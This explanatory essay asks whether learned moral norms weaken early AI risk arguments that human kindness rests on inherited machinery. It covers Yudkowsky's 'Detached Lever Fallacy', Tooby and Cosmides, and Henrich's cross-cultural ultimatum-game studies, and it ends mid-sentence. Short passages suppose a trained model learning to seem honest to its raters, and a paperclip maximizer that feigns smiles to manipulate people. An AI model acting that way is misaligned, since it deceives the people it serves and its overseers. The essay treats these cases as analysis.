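# Culturally learned moral norms and the genetic argument in early AI risk writing

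## The question and the terms it needs

People learn much of their morality. A child learns from parents, playmates and neighbours what counts as a fair share or a broken promise, and would have learned somewhat different answers in another country. This bears on an argument in early writing about AI risk. Some writers held that human kindness depends on inherited machinery that natural selection built over millions of years, so an AI without that machinery would not turn out kind merely because kind people had brought it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* compared a loving upbringing to a control lever that someone pries off the bridge of one spaceship and carries to another, leaving behind the machinery it controlled.

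The case for expecting unkind AI includes a premise about human beings. Does it lose that premise if people learn much of their morality from those around them? Someone might say yes, because a machine that reads what people write might learn whatever a child can learn from other people. Someone else might say no, because learning depends on the learner. A child and a cat can grow up in the same household, but only the child comes to hold views about fairness. These two people may agree on every fact about how children grow up and still misunderstand each other, because "learning morality" can mean several things.

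### Norms, emotions and adaptations

A moral norm is a shared rule about how to treat others that people uphold by approval, blame or punishment. For example, in most places no law forbids pushing into a queue, but anyone who does it will draw glares and probably a remark. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, the philosophers Sripada and Stich (2012) define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which holds whether or not any institution recognises it. Norms cover far more than morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk, and researchers still disagree about how to distinguish moral norms from other norms.

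Moral emotions are feelings, such as sympathy, guilt, shame or indignation, that move people to follow moral norms or to enforce them. A man who breaks a drill he borrowed from a neighbour and cannot settle until he replaces it is acting on guilt. If he had kept quiet, the neighbour might have been indignant enough to enforce the norm.

Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it can come apart, and the word for the step between them is internalization: the process by which a learned norm becomes something a person wants to follow for its own sake. Consider two diners who both know that one leaves a tip. One tips even in a town she will never visit again. The other tips only where the waiter will remember him, and if the waiter's good opinion stopped mattering, so would the tip. The rule is the same in both heads, but only the first diner has internalized it. (She may still stiff a waiter on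 a bad day. Internalization gives a person a motive, and other motives can beat it.)

*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue about what artificial general intelligence would want, discusses a version of the same problem from child psychology. Parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". The two lessons produce the same behaviour as long as somebody is watching.

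An adaptation is an inherited trait that natural selection built because it aided survival or reproduction. One example is the blink that shuts the eye when something flies at it. Adaptations can also be flexible. *Beyond nature versus culture*, by the behavioural scientist Nettle, gives the example of grasshoppers, many species of which have a green and a dark form. A young grasshopper grows up dark on burnt ground and green on grass, and the offspring of dark parents will turn green if moved to a grassy field. The environment determines the colour, but the capacity to match the ground is genetic, and selection favoured it because predators have more trouble spotting an insect that matches. Whether a grasshopper's colour is "in the genes" therefore depends on whether the question is about the colour itself or the capacity to match the ground.

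### The content claim and the machinery claim

The same ambiguity runs through arguments about morality, and it is easiest to see in language. A baby born to French parents but raised by a Japanese family will speak Japanese, because no one inherits a particular language. But the baby, unlike the family's cat, does inherit the ability to learn whatever language the household speaks.

Applied to morality, the distinction yields two separate claims about genes:

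- **The content claim:** genes fix the content of human morality, for example how much it is fair to share.
- **The machinery claim:** genes supply the capacities by which people acquire moral norms and come to care about them.

A person can accept the machinery claim and reject the content claim without contradiction, just as a linguist can believe that the capacity for language is inborn without believing that French is. The evolutionary biologist Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, takes roughly this position and uses the same comparison with language. He thinks much of the long quarrel between scientists and philosophers over the biology of morality arose because the scientists had in mind the disposition to judge actions right or wrong, while the philosophers had in mind the codes by which people judge them. Ayala finds the same distinction in Darwin, who thought it highly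 probable, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level, though not necessarily the same moral sense as ours.

People who agree on the machinery claim can still disagree about what the machinery is. Ayala reduces the capacity for ethics to three abilities that he argues come with high intelligence: foreseeing the consequences of one's actions, making value judgments and choosing between courses of action. In his view, selection favoured intelligence, and the moral sense followed as a by-product (an "exaptation", in biologists' terms). If he is right, any sufficiently intelligent system might have a moral sense too. That inference is complicated by the fact that Darwin's sentence makes social instincts a condition as well as intellect, and being able to judge an act wrong is not obviously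 the same as minding that it is wrong.

Sripada and Stich propose a more specialised model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An inborn acquisition mechanism detects behaviour indicating that a norm exists, infers the norm's content and passes it to an inborn execution mechanism. This second mechanism stores the norm, detects the situations to which it applies, and generates the motivation to comply with it and to punish people who break it. The stored norms all come from the surrounding community, but the motivation attaches to them automatically, so on this model humans internalize norms because of how their minds are built.

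Other theorists draw the boundary between inherited and learned elsewhere. Some who compare moral learning to learning grammar suggest that people inherit a few particular norms, perhaps those against incest or intentional harm, which is a limited version of the content claim. The psychologist Celia Heyes thinks more is learned. In her account, children start with general-purpose learning abilities and acquire the specialised mechanisms for thinking and talking about explicit rules from their culture, much as they acquire reading or chess. On this view, people learn part of the machinery along with the content, although the general learning abilities must still have another source.

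### Transmitted and evoked culture

When two communities hold different norms, the natural explanation is that each has taught its own. Differences between groups that arise because people learn from one another are called transmitted culture. Family recipes are an everyday example, and Nettle gives the example of carpet designs. Natural selection cannot have built every possible carpet pattern into the human brain, with a cue to trigger each one, so weavers must learn their patterns from other weavers or invent them.

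Groups can also differ because the same evolved mind responds to different local conditions. Such differences are called evoked culture. People on a street with many burglaries lock their doors and are wary of strangers. If they moved to a quiet village, most would probably relax after a while without anyone teaching them to. Nettle repeats a comparison with a jukebox, which holds all its tracks from the start and plays whichever one the local environment selects. He suggests that ideals of body size work like this. Fat is a useful reserve where food often runs short, so an evolved mind might come to find larger bodies attractive there and thinner ones attractive where food is plentiful.

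A norm about sharing could have either origin. Suppose a band of hunters divides every large kill equally. Perhaps the elders taught the young this rule, or perhaps any group whose luck varied so much from day to day would come to feel that equal division was right. Nettle's account suggests one way to tell these apart. A purely evoked pattern should change when conditions change, whereas a tradition can persist after the conditions that once made it useful are gone.

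The difference affects what an outsider could learn. Transmitted norms pass between people through example, correction and talk, and some of that talk ends up in writing. If a norm were purely evoked, people would already have the possible responses in them, and a learner who lacked those responses might find little to copy. Evoked culture also makes the content claim less clear, because genes could shape what people think is fair in each kind of environment even though people in different environments disagree. Hardly anyone doubts that both kinds of culture exist. According to Prosocial World's *Developing the Field Site Concept for the Study of Cultural Evolution*, evolutionary psychologists put more emphasis on evoked culture, while theorists of cultural evolution put more on transmitted culture.

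### Four games about sharing and punishing

People can say what they think is fair without giving up any money, so researchers often have them divide real money. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, describes games for measuring social preferences, meaning how people rank different allocations of material payoffs. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues used three such games in fifteen small-scale societies. The players were anonymous to one another, though not to the experimenters, and played once for at least a day's local wages. These conditions remove most of the selfish reasons for being generous, because the other player will never learn who they were and so can't reward or punish them later.

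In all the games, researchers compare real players with a pure money-maximizer, an imaginary player who wants only to take home as much money as possible and expects everyone else to want the same. The comparison is useful even if no such people exist, because it gives a definite prediction and researchers can measure how far real players depart from it.

**The dictator game** is the simplest game. The experimenter gives two players a sum of money, and one of them decides how to divide it. The other has no say, so a player who wanted only to maximize their own money would give nothing.

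**The ultimatum game** adds a right of refusal. One player, the proposer, offers part of the sum to the other, the responder, who knows the total. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is 100 coins and the proposer offers 20. A money-maximizing responder accepts because 20 coins are better than none. Such a responder would accept even one coin for the same reason, so a money-maximizing proposer who foresaw this would offer one and keep 99. An offer of 20 is therefore already higher than a money-maximizing proposer would make. If the responder rejects it, the responder gives up 20 coins and the proposer loses the other 80. Economists call this costly punishment because the responder pays to make someone else worse off. The two will never knowingly meet again, so the responder cannot recover the 20 coins through better treatment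 later.

Offers are harder to interpret than rejections. A proposer might offer 40 out of kindness, because they believe 40 is the proper share, or out of calculation. If a selfish proposer expects responders to reject 20 half the time and never to reject 40, offering 20 would earn 40 coins on average (half of 80), while offering 40 would earn a certain 60, so the generous-looking offer is more profitable. This is a good reason to run the dictator game as well, where nobody can refuse and so fear of rejection cannot influence the offer.

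In the **third-party punishment game**, two players play a dictator game while an onlooker with their own money can pay to reduce the dictator's takings. For example, an onlooker with 50 coins might be able to spend 10 to take 30 from the dictator. Nobody receives the spent coins, and the player who received a poor share gets no compensation. A money-maximizing onlooker never pays, whatever the dictator does.

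Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, call this third-party or "altruistic" punishment, and rejection in the ultimatum game second-party or "spiteful" punishment. A responder who rejects 20 coins may be upholding a norm of fair division or may be angry at a personal slight. An onlooker who pays to punish has suffered no slight, so the punishment looks more like enforcement of a shared rule.

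**The public goods game** sets each player's interest against the group's. In one version, every player receives some money and secretly decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half, or sometimes doubles it, and divides it equally among all the players, whether they contributed or not. Suppose four players have 100 coins each and the fund grows by half. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 400 to 600 and each player ends with 150. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, the fund grows from 300 to 450 and each player receives 112.5. The player who contributed nothing also keeps the original 100 and ends with 212.5. A player gets back only 0.375 of each coin they contribute, so a money-maximizer contributes nothing, and four money-maximizers end with 100 each when they could have had 150. Henrich and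 colleagues also used a version in which players take money out of a common pool. The payoffs have the same structure, and a money-maximizer takes as much as the rules allow.

Researchers who study how play differs across societies often compare it with market integration, the extent to which a community lives by buying and selling. Market integration is low for a family that grows or hunts nearly all its own food and high for one that buys its dinner at a shop.

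### How a language model learns

The AI systems most often at issue today are language models, programs that produce text by predicting how a passage will continue. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text, which can include advice columns, court judgments and novels in which somebody breaks a promise and the other characters react. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts the numbers inside it to make the word that actually came next more probable. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may give it examples of good answers to imitate, train it on people's ratings of its answers, or reward it for finishing tasks. Like the parents of the punished child, they may not teach what they intend. A reward for honest answers could teach the model honesty, or it could teach it to produce whatever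 the person giving the reward will take for honesty.

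## What early AI risk writers said about genes, culture and kindness

Yudkowsky often met people who hoped to make an AI safe by bringing it up well. On this plan, someone builds a machine that starts out like an infant and gives it parents who are kind but sometimes strict. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2008 he wrote *Detached Lever Fallacy* to explain why he expected the plan to fail. The essay is informal and moves quickly between AI, biology and Soviet history, so it helps to put the argument in order:

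1. When a child becomes kind after a kind upbringing, the kindness is a conditional response. Under different treatment, the same child might have turned out differently.
2. A conditional response needs machinery in the learner that detects the condition and produces the response.
3. In humans, natural selection built that machinery.
4. An AI has such machinery only if its makers supply it.

If all four claims are true, a kind upbringing gives no reason to expect an AI to be kind unless its makers have built in whatever turns such an upbringing into kindness.

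Yudkowsky thinks a machine could in principle be kind, because silicon could do anything that carbon does. He objects to raising an AI whose internal design nobody has specified and relying on its upbringing to make it kind. His extreme case is a program that always takes whatever action leads to the most paperclips. Loving parents would not change its goal, because nothing in its design would make it adopt a new goal in response to affection.

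The argument also assumes from the start that upbringing shapes people. If children in two societies grow up with different ideas about a fair share, Yudkowsky can count the difference as another conditional response to upbringing.

### Fur coats, apples and creoles

Yudkowsky's main illustration is an animal that grows a fur coat only in cold weather. It needs genes for growing the coat, a way to sense cold, and a connection between the sensor and the coat. Someone who moves the animal to a cold place and sees it grow fur may conclude that the cold caused the growth and genes had no part. According to Yudkowsky, biologists had several disputes in which one side claimed that an organism's response to its surroundings had bypassed evolution, without noticing that the ability to respond was itself an elaborate adaptation. Evolutionary psychologists later had the same dispute about culture.

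He thinks people make the mistake because they can see the lever change, while the machinery is hidden and stays the same. Some AI programs stored statements such as "apple is a fruit" but had none of the abilities of a person who reads the word "apple", who can remember the taste, recognise an apple from a new angle and bite into one. Upbringing misleads people in the same way. People who compare families notice the parenting, because both parents and children differ from one family to another, but they overlook the human brain because every child has one.

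Yudkowsky grants that culture can hold a great deal of complexity, but says people have "still acquired" it "as a conditional genetic response". To show how much the learner contributes, he suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon or send a lizard to college. He is relying on the machinery claim from the previous section, since the fish would fail to become a Mormon even if genes had no influence on what Mormons believe.

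Learners may also produce things they were never exposed to. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, where some children grow up among adults who speak a mixture of makeshift languages without a proper grammar, yet end up speaking a language that has one. He concludes that growing brains supply the missing syntax. Linguists dispute how much of a creole's grammar comes from the children and how much comes from languages the adults already spoke, so the example is less settled than he suggests. But if he is even partly right, the plan of raising an AI in a kind household has another problem, because a different kind of learner might take something from that household that no child would.

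### What Yudkowsky took from Tooby and Cosmides

For more on the limits of culture, Yudkowsky refers readers to Steven Pinker's book *The Blank Slate* (2002) and to "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), a chapter by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides that already contains much of his reasoning. Tooby and Cosmides criticized what they named the Standard Social Science Model, in which infants start with a few general abilities and society provides nearly everything else. They agreed that infants everywhere have essentially the same endowment, so genes do not explain why groups differ, but they denied that the contents of the mind must therefore come from society.

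Tooby and Cosmides start their case with flexibility. A lump of clay can take any shape, but nothing in the clay picks out a useful one. An animal that flexible would soon die, because most of the things an animal could do are fatal within hours, days or weeks. To be usefully flexible, an animal needs a target (such as finding food), a way to work out which action will reach the target in the present circumstances, and the ability to carry out that action. Clay lacks the first two, which Tooby and Cosmides call a "guidance system". They argue that flexible behaviour could evolve only together with such a system.

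Suppose a learner can do any of 100 things each minute. Over two minutes it could follow 100 × 100 = 10,000 different sequences of actions, and over six minutes 100⁶, or a trillion. It cannot try them all or work out where each would lead, so it needs guidance that rules out nearly all of them in advance.

Learning from other people raises the same difficulty. A child sees a small sample of what adults do and has to infer the rules behind it, although any number of rules would fit. Tooby and Cosmides therefore dislike the phrase "transmitted culture", which suggests that adults do the work of passing culture on. Most adults are just going about their business, and the child's mind has to reconstruct what they know. The jukebox comparison that Nettle repeats comes from this chapter and is very close to Yudkowsky's lever. The place and date select which song the jukebox plays, but they did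 not compose the song.

Tooby and Cosmides object that social scientists use the word "learning" the way biologists once used "protoplasm". Biologists said that living things were made of protoplasm, which gave a name to what they could not explain, and then treated the name as the explanation. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint, that people talk as if there were some magic stuff in the environment and the only difficulty were getting it into the AI.

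Tooby and Cosmides also draw a stronger conclusion, that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, including ones for recognising faces, looking after children, making friends and exchanging favours. They say that no known general problem-solving strategy can solve any problem of motivation. If this is right, a general learner could watch people indefinitely without learning what to want. But the argument from flexibility shows only that a learner needs guidance, not how much of that guidance must be about morality. A child who likes approval and imitates admired adults might have enough guidance to pick up the local norms. Yudkowsky doesn't need to settle this, because his argument requires only that a human learner brings something an AI might lack.

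Yudkowsky does need the machinery to be the same in nearly everyone, and he took that idea from them too. In a draft for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) imagines an adaptation that works only if an animal has ten particular genes. If half the population carries each gene, independently of the others, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the animals, or 1 in 1,024, will have all ten. A gene that helps only alongside the nine others will then hardly ever help, so selection will favour it only weakly. Complicated machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, with each new gene depending on genes that nearly every member of the species already has. Robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but they all have wings. The reasoning applies to machinery with many interdependent parts. People could still inherit different settings of it, such as a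 quicker or slower temper.

### Do conditional responses need more genes?

Yudkowsky calls it a truism of evolutionary biology that a conditional response takes more genetic complexity than an unconditional one. If growing a fur coat takes genes *c*, sensing cold takes genes *s*, and connecting the two takes genes *w*, then an animal that is always furry needs *c*, while one that grows fur in the cold needs *c* + *s* + *w*. If the animal can already sense cold for some other purpose, the only extra genes it needs are *w*.

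The comparison works because the conditional design contains all of the unconditional one. This isn't true of every conditional trait. Siamese cats have dark fur on their ears, paws and tails because their version of a pigment-making enzyme works poorly at normal body temperature and better in the cooler parts of the body. Their colour depends on temperature, yet they have no special sensor for it, only an altered form of a gene that other cats also have. But this pattern is an accident of chemistry. When a response regularly benefits the animal, as the winter coat does, there must be a reason why it suits the condition, and the truism is plausible for responses of that kind.

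A reader raised a more serious exception in the comments on the essay, a learner that can acquire many responses. He thought the truism failed wherever general intelligence was involved. He wrote that a creature that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902 but not 6 by 13 would probably take more complexity to build than one that can do all three. Another reader replied that this is true of algorithms in general, intelligent or not, and depends on whether one thinks of multiplication as a procedure or as a large table of answers.

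A table of the products of all whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and every further product makes it longer. The multiplication method that children learn at school is short and covers every case, and it would need extra instructions only to get one case wrong. A general learner is like the method. If fixing one norm directly takes *r* units of genetic information, and building a mechanism that can learn norms takes *g* units, then fixing *k* norms takes *k* × *r* units. The mechanism takes *g* units however many norms it learns, so it needs less genetic information once *k* is greater than *g*/*r*. If it took as much information as fifty fixed norms (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), it would need less from the fifty-first norm on. People learn many norms and would have learned a different set elsewhere, so the truism does not hold for learned norms taken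 one at a time.

The argument about AI mostly holds even if moral norms are learned from culture. However many norms the learning mechanism can acquire, the mechanism itself still has to be built, and a lizard sent to college would lack it. But Yudkowsky has less reason to think that the mechanism must be specific to kindness. Perhaps the one that lets a child learn table manners and the rules of football is enough for learning kindness too.

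Someone who sides with Yudkowsky could answer that learning table manners is the easy part. A general learner might learn how kind people behave without wanting to behave that way, like the diner who tipped only when the waiter would remember him. The mechanism that supplies the motive would then most need explaining. The fur-coat comparison doesn't help with that, because it treats the response as a single thing that an animal either has or lacks.

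Yudkowsky also concludes from the truism that programmers would find it easier to write an AI that is nice unconditionally than one that becomes nice if it has loving parents. That follows if they write both by hand and already know how to write "nice". But niceness is much harder to specify than fur. Someone would have to say what it requires in every situation, and this begins to look like the long table of products. It might be easier to build a system that learns niceness from examples.

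Yudkowsky accepts an AI that gets information from people, but he objects to copying the way human children get it. He thinks it would be stupid and dangerous to build a naughty AI that tests its limits until someone spanks it, when it could simply ask. A commenter warned that people often give embellished or plainly wrong answers, which the AI would have to recognize.

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

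The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that treating a program like a human child would be nowhere near enough. He then asked whether Yudkowsky would agree that a grown AI's state would depend on the environment it grew up in. Yudkowsky agreed that it would if someone had designed it to, and in whatever way the design specified. To avoid the fallacy, he suggested saying that the grown AI depends on how its makers programmed the child AI to depend on the environment.

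This brings the two men's views fairly close. Upbringing can affect the result, and how it does so depends on the design. Another reader had said more bluntly that you can create a kindly AI by giving it nice parents, but "you would need some other stuff as well". Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule that out. The remaining dispute is over how hard the other stuff is to build, and whether developers could build it without understanding it.

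Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make a slighted AI hate them and plot rebellion. A commenter objected that programs constantly do things nobody wrote into them line by line. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had meant only that there is no reason to expect specifically humanlike drives to appear by themselves. That defence works for a program built without reference to human behaviour, but it is weaker for a system that developers train to reproduce what humans write, because the training gives at least some reason to expect humanlike behaviour, whatever internal processes produce it. Later writers have restated the argument to cover trained systems, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, predicts that such systems would more likely be indifferent to humanity than hate it.

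Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky was unfair to an older generation of AI researchers, which included Hanson. He said that programmers gave data structures suggestive names such as "fruit" because this was sensible practice, and that as a group they did not imagine the name gave the computer everything people know about fruit. Yudkowsky replied that a substantial fraction of them, including some leaders of the field, had made that mistake. They did not settle the disagreement, but the argument about upbringing does not depend on who was right.

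### Spite needs machinery too

Yudkowsky had used the same biological reasoning to reassure people in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length account of how to design an AI that benefits humans. He imagines someone punching an AI in the nose. A human who takes a punch feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist without thinking, but a young AI might notice that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time.

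Yudkowsky argued that before an AI would hit back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that the target was the AI as a whole rather than a part such as its memory chips, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans don't need this reasoning because natural selection gave them an instinct to retaliate, and such complex adaptations "don't materialize in source code". He made a similar argument about selfishness. Selection built human goals around the person who has them, so a mind that selection did not build need not have goals centred on itself, and its designer would have no selfishness to suppress. He thought this was one of the only reasons a friendly AI was possible at all.

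An AI without human mental machinery would inherit neither resentment nor kindness. The 2001 work sounds hopeful because the designer it describes deliberately builds an AI with the goal of benefiting people. The designers Yudkowsky criticises in *Detached Lever Fallacy* rely on the AI's parents to instil that goal.

The earlier work also separates the content of morality from the mental machinery behind it more plainly than the essay does. Yudkowsky writes that the part of morality people argue about is "the icing on the cake", and that the unnoticed machinery they use to argue would be far harder to reproduce. In his view, an AI with good enough machinery could learn the rest by asking its programmers about particular cases and their reasons. It might even learn from a teacher who answered from gut instinct, though he stresses the "might" and warns that this could go wrong in several obvious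 ways unless the AI starts with strong ideas about what to absorb. So in 2001 he already thought an AI could get much of its moral content from people, provided that somebody had solved the harder problem of building the learner.

Yudkowsky supposed that an advanced AI would have read large archives of the internet and come across thousands or millions of hints that people hit back. In a footnote, he granted that even a fairly stupid AI could retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature, but he did not trust it to do only that. It might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it.

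### Prediction without sympathy

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by using one's own brain as a model of theirs. A sympathetic person also hurts when someone else hurts and smiles when someone else smiles. He suggests that sympathy may have started with relatives and then spread to allies. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many situations, so selection did not have to build an abstract wish for relatives to get what they want. An animal that shares its allies' pleasures and pains will do them favours and avoid making them angry.

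An AI could predict people and understand their feelings very well without sharing any of those feelings. It could build a separate model of a human mind and consult it, as an engineer consults a model of a bridge. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that is still too weak to get its way without human help. It would treat people as machines with buttons, and it might display a smile to make them more useful to it.

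Yudkowsky's account of how sympathy originated is speculative. He qualifies its first step with "maybe", and he relies on mirror neurons (cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same), whose role in human sympathy researchers still dispute. But his claim about the paperclip maximizer does not depend on that account. It requires only that predicting a feeling is different from sharing it, which most people know from dealing with a skilled manipulator.

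### Where the writing leans towards the content claim

Yudkowsky's argument that a kind upbringing would not be enough to make an AI kind depends only on the claim that humans inherit the mental machinery that responds to such an upbringing. Elsewhere he makes further claims about what people inherit, and evidence from different societies could count against some of them.

*Detached Lever Fallacy* says Marxists found that posters and childhood indoctrination could not produce perfect Soviet workers, and that no known childhood environment produces selfless humans. This is a limited claim about the content of morality, that genes rule out some answers to how much it is fair to share but do not settle the question. The Soviet example is poor evidence for it, because Soviet children also watched how the adults around them behaved, and many of those adults were not selfless. A child who grew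 up selfish might have been unable to absorb the official morality, or might have learned a different, unofficial morality from those adults.

He also suggests that people may have an innate tendency to return kindness with kindness and hatred with hatred. He points to Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If he is right, some form of reciprocity should appear in every society, even where people disagree about what counts as a kindness. He allows for exceptions, saying that too much unconditional kindness spoils a child and that many abused children grow up to be decent adults.

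Yudkowsky (2006) makes broader claims about what all humans share, concluding that any complex machinery in the human mind must be universal, and that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions. This is much narrower than a claim that morality is the same everywhere. People in two societies might all feel anger and still disagree about whether getting a small share of the meat is a reason for it.

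*Sympathetic Minds* makes the boldest suggestion, a guess that sympathy is "on" by default in humans and that a culture has to switch it off. Yudkowsky writes that some cultures help strangers and some eat them, and he asks which of the two people have to be told to do. He says he is unsure of his guess and that his knowledge of anthropology is limited. If he is right, people who have learned no rule against helping strangers should show them some care, even strangers who can never repay it. This is hard to test, because every society teaches its children something about strangers. If villagers playing an economic game gave an anonymous partner almost nothing, the result wouldn't show whether their sympathy was off to begin with or their elders had switched it off.

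## Economic games played in small-scale societies

Economists first tried the ultimatum game on university students, and students in different countries played it similarly. In Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Yogyakarta, Indonesia, the average offer was 44 or 45 percent of the money, and responders often refused offers below 20 percent. A review of many such experiments put the average offer at 40 percent, as Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) note in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. Some economists attributed the pattern to an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing people, or both. If the pattern had held everywhere, it would have been good evidence for the content claim, because people with little else in common would have agreed on roughly how much it is fair to share.

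### The Machiguenga

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who live in the Peruvian Amazon by hunting, fishing, gathering and growing manioc. A Machiguenga family produces nearly everything it needs, and families hardly ever work together. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) describes 21 games in a village of 260 people. Each pair divided 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people. The average offer was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent. Ten of the 21 offers were below 20 percent, yet responders refused only one offer in total.

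Henrich then ran a nearly identical experiment with 15 pairs of anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He used the same script and test questions but raised the stake to $160, which was also about 2.3 days' pay for the students. Their department had about 70 members, similar to the village's adult population. The students offered 48 percent on average. Nobody offered less than 20 percent, and nobody refused an offer.

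The Machiguenga and Los Angeles experiments weren't perfectly matched. The Machiguenga heard the rules in Spanish, their second language, and then in translation, and Henrich had to turn several people away because they couldn't answer his test questions after more than half an hour of explanation. But confusion doesn't explain the low offers very well, because the players' later explanations fit how they played. Several responders said they would always accept any money, whatever the proposer kept. They seemed to see being the responder as bad luck and didn't seem to feel cheated by the proposer. In Los Angeles, players said they would refuse "unfair" offers, usually meaning less than 25 percent, and some proposers said they had offered half in case the responder would refuse less.

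A few Machiguenga did offer half. They called it fair, and they were sure that other Machiguenga would have accepted less. All of them had had more contact with Westerners than their neighbours had, especially with North American missionaries, and Henrich suggests that they may have picked up their idea of fairness from them. That would be a small example of adults learning a norm from outsiders, but with so few people, those already inclined to share may also have been the ones who got on best with missionaries.

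### Fifteen societies

The result from one village could have been a fluke, so twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. The societies included foragers, herders, small farmers and people who clear and burn forest to make gardens. Henrich and colleagues report ultimatum games with 564 pairs, along with six public goods games and three dictator games.

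Average offers varied far more among the societies than they had among the groups of students. Henrich and colleagues give a range of 26 to 58 percent in their text, but their summary table runs from 25 percent for the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent for the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia. The figures for individual societies below come from the table.

Responders also differed in how often they refused offers. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 percent of the money or less. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, refused 24 percent of all offers and 9 of the 21 offers that were for a fifth or less. The Aché of Paraguay also refused no offers, but almost all their offers were close to half, so responders had little reason to refuse.

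In the ultimatum game, some proposers among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as offers below half. Neither someone trying to maximize their money nor someone who simply dislikes getting less than the other player would play this way. Henrich and colleagues link this behavior to the way people in these villages gain status by giving gifts. Someone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, owes something in return, and the giver may ask for it at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as support in a dispute. Until they reciprocate, they rank below the giver. People therefore often refuse very large gifts, and a player who grew up there might see an offer of 60 percent from a stranger as that kind of gift.

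Other results also resemble everyday life. When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, a designated person cuts it into shares fixed in advance for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. In the game, 63 percent of Lamalera proposers divided the stake equally. The Aché spread meat evenly among households, and successful hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, so as not to seem boastful. The Hadza also share meat, but with complaints, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak theirs into camp. The Aché and the Hadza had both lived by foraging within living memory, yet their offers fell near opposite ends of the study's range. However, these comparisons were made after the results were known, and someone who knows a society well can probably find a custom to match almost any average.

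Because twelve people ran the games in remote places, the procedures varied. The researcher with the Aché compared the game to how the Aché divide the fat of hunted animals, which may have made players think of sharing. In Lamalera the players divided packs of cigarettes worth about ten days' wages, to avoid the appearance of gambling, and responders faced made-up offers. Such details probably don't account for most of the differences between groups, since Henrich used the same procedure with three groups and still got average offers of 26 percent from the Machiguenga, 34 percent from the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent from the UCLA students. Small samples are also a concern, as two of the averages rest on only ten pairs each.

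The results rule out a simple version of the content claim, in which genes make people everywhere regard about half as the fair offer, but they don't rule out looser versions. No society's average offer was close to zero, and Henrich and colleagues say the patterns they found suggest limits to how far human social behaviour can vary.

### Were the proposers generous or cautious?

A selfish player who fears a refusal may make a high offer. To check for this, Henrich and colleagues used the responders' actual decisions to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most money on average. The average offer was higher than that in every society where they could make the estimate, and the gap was clear in about half of those societies. But the Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania offered roughly what a proposer trying to maximize earnings would.

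Risk aversion is an implausible explanation for the offers in several societies. Most people would take a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100, and some would accept much less than $50, but these proposers would have had to be far more cautious. In the mildest such case, the Shona of Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to be indifferent between four cents for certain and an even chance of keeping nine dollars out of ten. Someone that cautious could hardly take the risk of planting a crop. When the researchers offered gambles to Mapuche and Sangu players, both groups were risk-seeking, and players' risk preferences did not predict their offers.

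A better selfish explanation is that proposers did not know how often people would refuse, so they may have assumed the worst. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to see how much the most profitable offer could vary by chance. In six of the societies, the average offer was just above the highest of these estimates. The Machiguenga, for instance, offered 26 percent on average, and the highest estimate was 25 percent. Proposers in these societies behaved as if they had guessed the largest offer that anyone might refuse, then offered slightly more. The ultimatum game alone therefore cannot show whether they were being kind or were pessimistic about refusals.

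In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the offer. The Orma of Kenya gave away 31 percent on average, the Tsimane 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. All three gave less than they had offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal may well have raised some of those earlier offers, but few or none of the players kept everything. Among students, keeping everything is typically the most common choice, though the average gift is usually between 20 and 30 percent. Adults outside universities in industrialised countries give more, between 40 and 50 percent on average, so students do not represent even their own societies well.

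### Predicting a society's average offer

Henrich and colleagues then asked whether anything about a society predicted how its members would play. They ended up with two predictors:

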